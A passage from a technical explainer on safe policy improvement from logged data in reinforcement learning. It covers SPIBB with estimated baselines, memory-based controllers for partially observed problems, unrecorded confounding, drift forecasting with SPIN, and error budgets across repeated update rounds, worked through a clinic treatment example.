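The researchers tested the method on nine datasets of simulated robots learning to run or hop, with four training runs per setting. With T up to 1.5, a single actor and a chain of four did about equally well. With T above 1.5 and up to 10, the single actor averaged 41.9 and the chain 79.9. With T above 10, the averages fell to 19.3 for the single actor and 41.4 for the chain, and even the chain scored below 20 in 37.5% of these cases.

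The chain is therefore less sensitive to a badly chosen T, but it's unclear why. In a control experiment that kept the later actors close to the first actor instead of the one before them, they did slightly better on average. The researchers also identified the favourable ranges after seeing scores from running the policies in the simulator, which an organisation with only logs can't do. When they chose T on two types of robot and tried it on the third, the results were mixed.

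The paper does include an improvement bound, which shows how far it is from a safety guarantee:

improvement ≥ (a term that grows with the distance moved) − (optimisation errors) − 2 × epsilon

Epsilon is the largest error in the critic's assessment of the policies involved. The bound can't certify a policy, because it has no delta and takes as given an epsilon that can't be calculated from the logs. It also measures improvement by the average value of the policy's actions at the logged states, whereas real performance depends on the states the new policy would visit.

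Adversarially trained actor-critic methods come closer to safe policy improvement. They train the critic to fit the logs while rating the new policy as low as possible relative to the logged behaviour, and train the actor to do well even under this critic's ratings. The actor's objective is the worst-case difference from robust planning, with value functions in place of models. As in robust planning, the best policy under this objective can't have a negative worst-case difference.

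This robust improvement property holds across a range of settings for how pessimistic the critic is, which makes tuning less risky. But it requires that the critic's network can represent the true values and that training finds the best solution or one close to it. The organisation can't verify either condition from its logs, so a chosen delta would be only as reliable as those assumptions.

An organisation could still use a mainstream method to propose a policy and then certify it with the held-out test. This works best for short trajectories and a policy that chooses among a few actions with known probabilities. TD3+BC is a poor fit because it always picks one exact action from a continuous range, and the logs will almost never contain that action. Nearly every importance weight would therefore be zero, and the test would reject the policy. Adding randomness to the policy's actions would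 make the test possible, but the certificate would then apply only to the randomised version.

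## Checking the assumptions, deploying and repeating

Every guarantee so far assumes that the baseline's probabilities are known, that the baseline produced the logs, that the records contain everything that matters, and that the system will keep behaving as it did. A reviewer can check some assumptions in the logs, such as whether several state-action pairs share a probability. Checking others requires asking the people who made the decisions.

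### Estimating an unknown baseline

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, which a clinic usually doesn't have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them from observed frequencies. It divides N(s,a) by the number of visits to s, and if a state never appears in the logs, it gives every action there the same probability. If the clinic's logs show two injections in 200 relapses, the estimated probability of an injection is 1%.

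The price is an extra error term. If a method guarantees a loss of at most zeta when it has the true baseline, then with the estimated one the allowed loss is

zeta + 2 × R_max / (1 − gamma) × √( (3 × |S| × |A| + 4 × ln(1/delta′)) / (2n) )

and the failure probability rises from delta to delta + 2 × delta′. The user chooses delta′, and n is the number of trajectories. Ten thousand visits by a handful of patients count only as a handful, because each patient's visits depend on one another. Raising N_min doesn't shrink the new term either.

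With 200 patients and delta′ at 0.01, the clinic's extra term is about 6 points on a scale that ends at 10. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 182,000 patients. The proof is also weak where it applies SPIBB's guarantee as if the estimated baseline had produced the logs. The justification is that the estimate fits the logs at least as well as the true baseline does. But the estimate comes from those same logs, and the original guarantee is for a baseline fixed beforehand.

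The 2019 experiments are more encouraging. On 250,000 random environments with a strong baseline, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true probabilities, probably because the estimate is noisy. In a state with a single logged visit, the estimated baseline always takes the one action recorded there. The new policy gains if that action is good, and the planner can often avoid the state if it's bad. On small datasets, though, the worst runs did worse than those of ordinary SPIBB, and needed around 100 trajectories to catch up.

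The drawback was clearer in the helicopter simulator, where states are continuous and a neural network had to learn the baseline from the logged actions. The table gives the share of 1,000 datasets on which the new policy scored above the baseline's average.

| Method | Baseline's probabilities | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 58.2% | 97.3% |
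| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | Not needed | 0.6% | 87.6% |

With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline fell short of the true baseline's score of 2.27 on 42% of the datasets. Most of these shortfalls were modest, and only 1% of the policies scored below 1.43, whereas the reward-adjusted MDP averaged 0.37. But a 42% failure rate is not safe, so with logs this small it is better to use DPRL, which doesn't use the baseline's action probabilities, or to wait for more data. Software should log its action probabilities from the first day, since that takes almost no effort.

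### Logs from a different policy

An organisation may want to protect a policy that didn't produce its logs, for instance because a new guideline came in last year. The mismatch is easy to detect when the policy's probabilities are written down. If the guideline calls for injections in 1% of relapses and the logs record them in 20 of 200, a different policy produced the logs.

Laroche and colleagues tested this case in 2019 on their five-by-five grid. SPIBB still copied the usual baseline, but the logs came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. SPIBB beat its competitors again, but it wasn't completely safe when N_min was 10 or less and the logs held 20 trajectories or fewer. Relaxed SPIBB, which may drop rarely tried actions, usually beats the original but did slightly worse here. Actions that are rare in ordinary logs are often ones the baseline has reason to avoid, so their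 rarity is a useful signal that random logs don't provide.

Random logs are also a mild version of the problem, because they contain every action. Logs with few examples of an action the baseline often takes can do more damage. SPIBB tolerates bad estimates for frozen actions because the baseline seldom takes them, but this can fail when the logs come from a different policy. Suppose the clinic's new guideline gives injections to half of all relapsed patients, but the logs still contain only the two old injections, both successful. SPIBB freezes injections at 50% and evaluates them at a recovery rate of 100%. The guideline scores 7.80 in M-hat, but its true score is 6.55. Under the old baseline, the same two patients shifted the score by only 0.03. A planner that also chose how much to spend on preventing relapses would now spend too little, because M-hat understates the harm of relapses.

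Importance sampling works better, although long horizons remain a problem. The evaluation method in Thomas's dissertation accepts logs from one or more policies, since it weights each trajectory using the probabilities of the policy that produced it. The robust planning method of Bhardwaj and colleagues is another option.

### Memory in place of a hidden state

The Markov property fails when the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. Suppose that of the clinic's 198 relapse visits with tablets, 100 came right after a stable visit, and 60 of those patients recovered. The other 98 came after another relapse visit, and 39 recovered. The chance of recovery then seems to depend on how long the relapse has lasted. If the two-state model were right, a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. A reviewer can run this check on any log by splitting the visits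 to a state according to what came before.

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the policy has access to observations but not the full state. In general, the best policy needs the entire history. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, make the problem manageable by describing the baseline as a finite-state controller. A controller has a limited set of memory values, a rule that picks an action from the current memory and observation, and a rule that updates the memory. For example, "switch to injections after two failed courses of tablets" is a controller. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) gives a practical reason to use controllers, their efficiency once deployed.

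The method treats each pair of memory value and observation as a state. It computes the memory value for each log entry, counts as usual and runs SPIBB. This produces a new controller with the same memory but different action probabilities.

This is sound only if there is some number k such that every history of more than k observations is equivalent to one of at most k. Two histories are equivalent if each action has the same expected reward and the same probabilities for what happens next after either one. The clinic meets this condition if all that matters is whether the relapse is new. It doesn't if patients have one of two hidden forms of the disease and each response to treatment is a weak clue about which, because another response always adds information, however many have already been seen.

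The safety theorem has the same form as SPIBB's, but uses the number of memory-observation pairs instead of |S| and the number of observations as the exponent. For a clinic that remembers two observations, this lowers the logarithm in the bound from 20.2 to 9.1. As with two-way choices, however, the saving is doubtful because the smaller exponent covers single transitions and not whole options.

Simão and colleagues tested the method on three small problems, with 500 datasets for each setting. One was a maze in which the agent perceives only the walls around it. The maze nearly meets the condition for k = 2, and SPIBB was reliable on it even with N_min at 5, apart from a dip in the worst 1% of runs. The other two problems don't meet the condition for any k. In one, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. In the other, a voicemail system asks a user, over a noisy line, whether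 to keep a message. When the baseline remembered two observations, SPIBB was only slightly unreliable on these, and either a higher N_min or more memory fixed this.

In the voicemail system with a memoryless baseline, however, SPIBB's policies fell well below the baseline, and raising N_min to 50 didn't fix this. With more data, both SPIBB and plain optimisation still settled on policies worse than the baseline.

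This happens because randomness can partly substitute for memory. Suppose a robot without memory is in one of two rooms that look identical, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. If it always tries the left, it never gets out of the second room, but choosing a side at random on each attempt eventually gets it out of either. SPIBB keeps the baseline's random choices only where data are scarce. Where there are enough data, it replaces those choices with the single action that looks best.

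Giving the new policy one more observation of memory than the baseline solved the problem in the tests, but a longer memory requires more data. A clinic with two observations and three actions has 18 combinations to count with a memory of one observation and 54 with a memory of two, and the number roughly triples with each further observation. The held-out test doesn't need this extra data because it doesn't rely on the Markov property, so an organisation unsure how long a memory to use could run it as a second check.

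### Unrecorded reasons for past decisions

A longer memory can't help if the doctors acted on something that was never recorded. Simão and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the baseline depends only on the observed history. If that assumption is false, the logs are confounded, meaning that a hidden factor affected both the choice of treatment and the result.

Suppose relapses are either mild or severe. Doctors can tell which, but they don't record it, and they prefer injections for mild cases.

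| Patients | Injections: recovered / treated | Tablets: recovered / treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 480 / 800 (60%) | 140 / 200 (70%) |
| Severe | 40 / 200 (20%) | 240 / 800 (30%) |
| All, as the logs show them | 520 / 1,000 (52%) | 380 / 1,000 (38%) |

Tablets are better by 10 points for both kinds of patient, but in the logs injections look better by 14. A planner would prescribe injections to everyone and predict a recovery rate of 52%. The true rate would be 40%, below the 45% that the doctors achieve now. SPIBB wouldn't prevent this, since both treatments have 1,000 observations, far above any threshold used in practice. The change would also pass the held-out test, because the test's weights depend on the probability of treatment given the recorded state, which is 50% for everyone.

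No test on the logs can reveal the problem, because nobody knows how the patients who got injections would have done on tablets. Kallus and Zhou (2018) describe an example in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. An observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but in the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among the women on hormones that the researchers stopped that part early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

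The repair is to assume a limit on the hidden influence and plan for the worst case within it. Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a number, Gamma. Among patients with the same recorded state who would have the same result on a treatment, whether or not they got it, the odds of getting that treatment may differ from the logged odds for that state by a factor of at most Gamma. A Gamma of 1 means no hidden influence. In the example, injections would have cured 800 of the 2,000 patients, and 520 of those 800 got them. Their odds of getting injections were 1.86 to 1, compared with even odds overall, so Gamma must be at least 1.86 for this clinic.

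The method then reweights the patients, within these limits, to make the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline. Here it counts each failure on injections up to Gamma times as heavily as each success, and does the reverse for tablets. The results below use tablets for everyone as the baseline.

| Gamma | Lowest recovery rate on injections | Highest recovery rate on tablets | Choice |
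|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% | Injections |
| 1.2 | 47% | 42% | Injections |
| 2 | 35% | 55% | Tablets (the baseline) |

Above a Gamma of about 1.33, the method switches to the baseline, because some admissible explanation of the logs makes any use of injections harmful. Kallus and Zhou made this an explicit rule in their simulations, returning the baseline if the program found no policy with a worst-case gain. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the new policy is no worse than the baseline apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. But this holds only if Gamma is large enough. In the example, the method makes the wrong choice at a Gamma of 1.2, and data from more patients would only make that choice look better supported.

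The user has to pick Gamma without seeing the hidden factor. One approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by around 20% at most, but leaving out age changed them much more. An analyst who believes that no missing variable is as informative as age might protect against a Gamma of 1.2.

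The caution is a drawback when the treatment works well. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the observational hormone data and evaluated them on the trial data, adding an artificial treatment benefit whose size they varied. With a moderate benefit, the standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody at some values of Gamma. With a large benefit, almost everyone should have been treated, and the robust method did worse than the standard ones because it treated too few people.

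Later work has refined these calculations. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extends its own estimator to improvement over a baseline. In its simulations, the estimator stayed reliable as the confounding grew, while Kallus and Zhou's method did not. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* adds that maximising the worst-case outcome and maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline can lead to different policies only when there is unobserved confounding. All three papers deal with single decisions. For a treatment that runs over many visits, the safest remedy is still to record what the doctors look at, or to randomise some of the decisions.

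### Forecasting after a change

Even a perfect analysis of the logs describes only the past. Suppose injections cured 70% of patients six years ago and the rate has dropped by five points every year since, to 45%, while tablets have stayed at 50%. Injections look better than tablets because they average 57.5% over the six years, but next year they will probably cure only 40%.

If the system can change in any way at all, no method can give a guarantee, because any future performance is compatible with any log. Requiring the transition probabilities to change slowly isn't enough to rescue it. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that performance can shift between consecutive episodes by as much as

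gamma × R_max / (1 − gamma)² × (change in transition probabilities) + (change in rewards) / (1 − gamma)

and they give an example in which it does. With gamma at 0.9, a change of 0.01 in the probabilities from one patient to the next would allow performance to move by 0.9 points each time.

They therefore make an assumption about performance itself. Each policy's expected score must follow a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of simple curves such as sine waves, with independent noise around it. Their algorithm, SPIN, extends the held-out test with a forecast:

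1. For every past episode, use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have scored at that time.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Measure the uncertainty by flipping the signs of the curve's errors at random, refitting, and repeating this many times. Statisticians call this the wild bootstrap.
4. Do the same for the baseline, whose future score is also unknown.
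5. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, with each bound allowed to fail with probability delta/2.

Step 5 is the strict comparison that made the standard robust planning test so hard to pass. Both forecasts come from the same episodes, so forecasting their difference directly would probably be less wasteful.

The 2020 experiments, with delta set to 0.05, used a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests changed with the seasons and a diabetes simulator in which insulin sensitivity changed. The recommendation results below are averaged over many settings of each algorithm.

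| | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Failures with a test that assumes no drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Failures with forecasts but no test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement with SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement with a test that assumes no drift | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The ordinary test failed most often when the drift was slow. When drift is fast, returns vary so much that policies seldom pass the test, and the baseline stays in place. Slow drift leaves the returns looking steady, so policies pass even when their advantage is already fading. An organisation therefore can't dismiss drift just because its system changes gradually.

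SPIN's failure rate went slightly over its 5% limit, which isn't surprising because the wild bootstrap is exact only as the number of episodes goes to infinity, and the algorithm reuses old test data to save on new episodes. When nothing was drifting, its caution reduced the improvement by about a quarter. In the diabetes simulator, where performance doesn't always follow a smooth curve, SPIN still kept failures near the limit.

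The method doesn't cover sudden changes, such as a damaged robot or a new sensor, or changes that the policy itself causes. It also assumes that every logged policy gave every action some minimum probability. A standard goodness-of-fit test can show whether the smooth curve fits the past data, but it can't rule out a sudden change later.

The only defence against jumps is to keep monitoring after deployment. Leaving a random share of patients on the old policy gives a fair comparison, but it is slow. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a loss of 0.2 points with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 1,240 patients on each policy. Monitoring can therefore catch large losses quickly, but a small one may go unnoticed for years.

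### Error budgets for repeated rounds

Most organisations will update their policy more than once. For the repeated version of their held-out test, Thomas and colleagues stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2 × delta. Thomas's 2017 erratum corrects this limit to k × delta. At delta = 0.05, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after 20, at which point there is no guarantee.

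This is the union bound again, so the rounds don't have to be independent. If every round used fresh test data, the limit would be 1 − (1 − delta)^k, or 40% after ten rounds. The erratum leaves open whether this lower figure also applies to the 2015 algorithm, whose rounds share training data.

To keep the total at delta, the organisation has to spend less in each round. If it plans exactly ten rounds, it can use delta/10 every time. If it doesn't know how many there will be, round j can use

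delta / ( j × (j + 1) )

These shares never add up to more than delta, however many rounds follow. If delta is 0.05, the first round gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The data needed grows much more slowly than the shares shrink, because the error terms depend on the logarithm of the share. With the exact bound in the held-out test, the tenth round needs about 2.3 times as much data as a single test at 0.05.

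The allowed losses add up too, and dividing them among rounds takes more data. Suppose the clinic compares each new policy with the previous one and accepts a loss of up to 0.2 points each time. Ten rounds could take it from 7.02 to 5.02, which is worse than giving everyone injections, even if every round's guarantee held. Cutting the allowed loss, zeta, to 0.02 per round would keep the total at 0.2, but the data needed grow with 1/zeta², so every round would need 100 times as much.

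It's better to keep the reference point fixed. In the held-out test, the clinic can require every new policy to reach the original baseline's score minus 0.2, so the total loss can't exceed 0.2 however many rounds there are. The clinic can also raise the required level to the lower bound certified in the last round, which protects the gains too. SPIBB can't do this as easily because its guarantee is relative to the policy it copies. If it keeps copying the original baseline, its proof no longer applies, because the newer logs come from a different policy.

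### Why later logs cover less

Repeating the process also changes the data. In the state with four actions, the baseline's probabilities were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and SPIBB changed them to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Over the next 86 visits, the logs will gain about 26 examples of action 2 and nine of action 4. Added to the old counts, these are enough for both actions to meet the threshold of 10. In the second round, SPIBB can therefore change both actions' probabilities, and it will have good evidence for evaluating action 2.

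SPIBB will then move all the probability to whichever action looks best. After that, new logs contain only that action in this state. If the organisation works from recent logs alone, as it should when the system drifts, the other three actions have a count of zero and SPIBB keeps their probability at zero, even if one of them has become the best choice. The held-out test can't evaluate a policy that uses them either, because there are no trajectories with those actions to reweight.

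Laroche and colleagues say that the good results of relaxed SPIBB may not extend to repeated rounds, where it may be better to keep trying the rare actions that the method drops.

The obvious remedy is to give every action a minimum probability. If the clinic prescribes injections 1% of the time, it scores less than 0.01 points lower than if it always prescribed tablets, but it sees the results of only two injections a year. At 10%, it would see about 20 a year and score about 0.09 points lower. Some patients would then be getting a treatment for the sake of the data, so the clinic would need to run a trial and ask for their consent.
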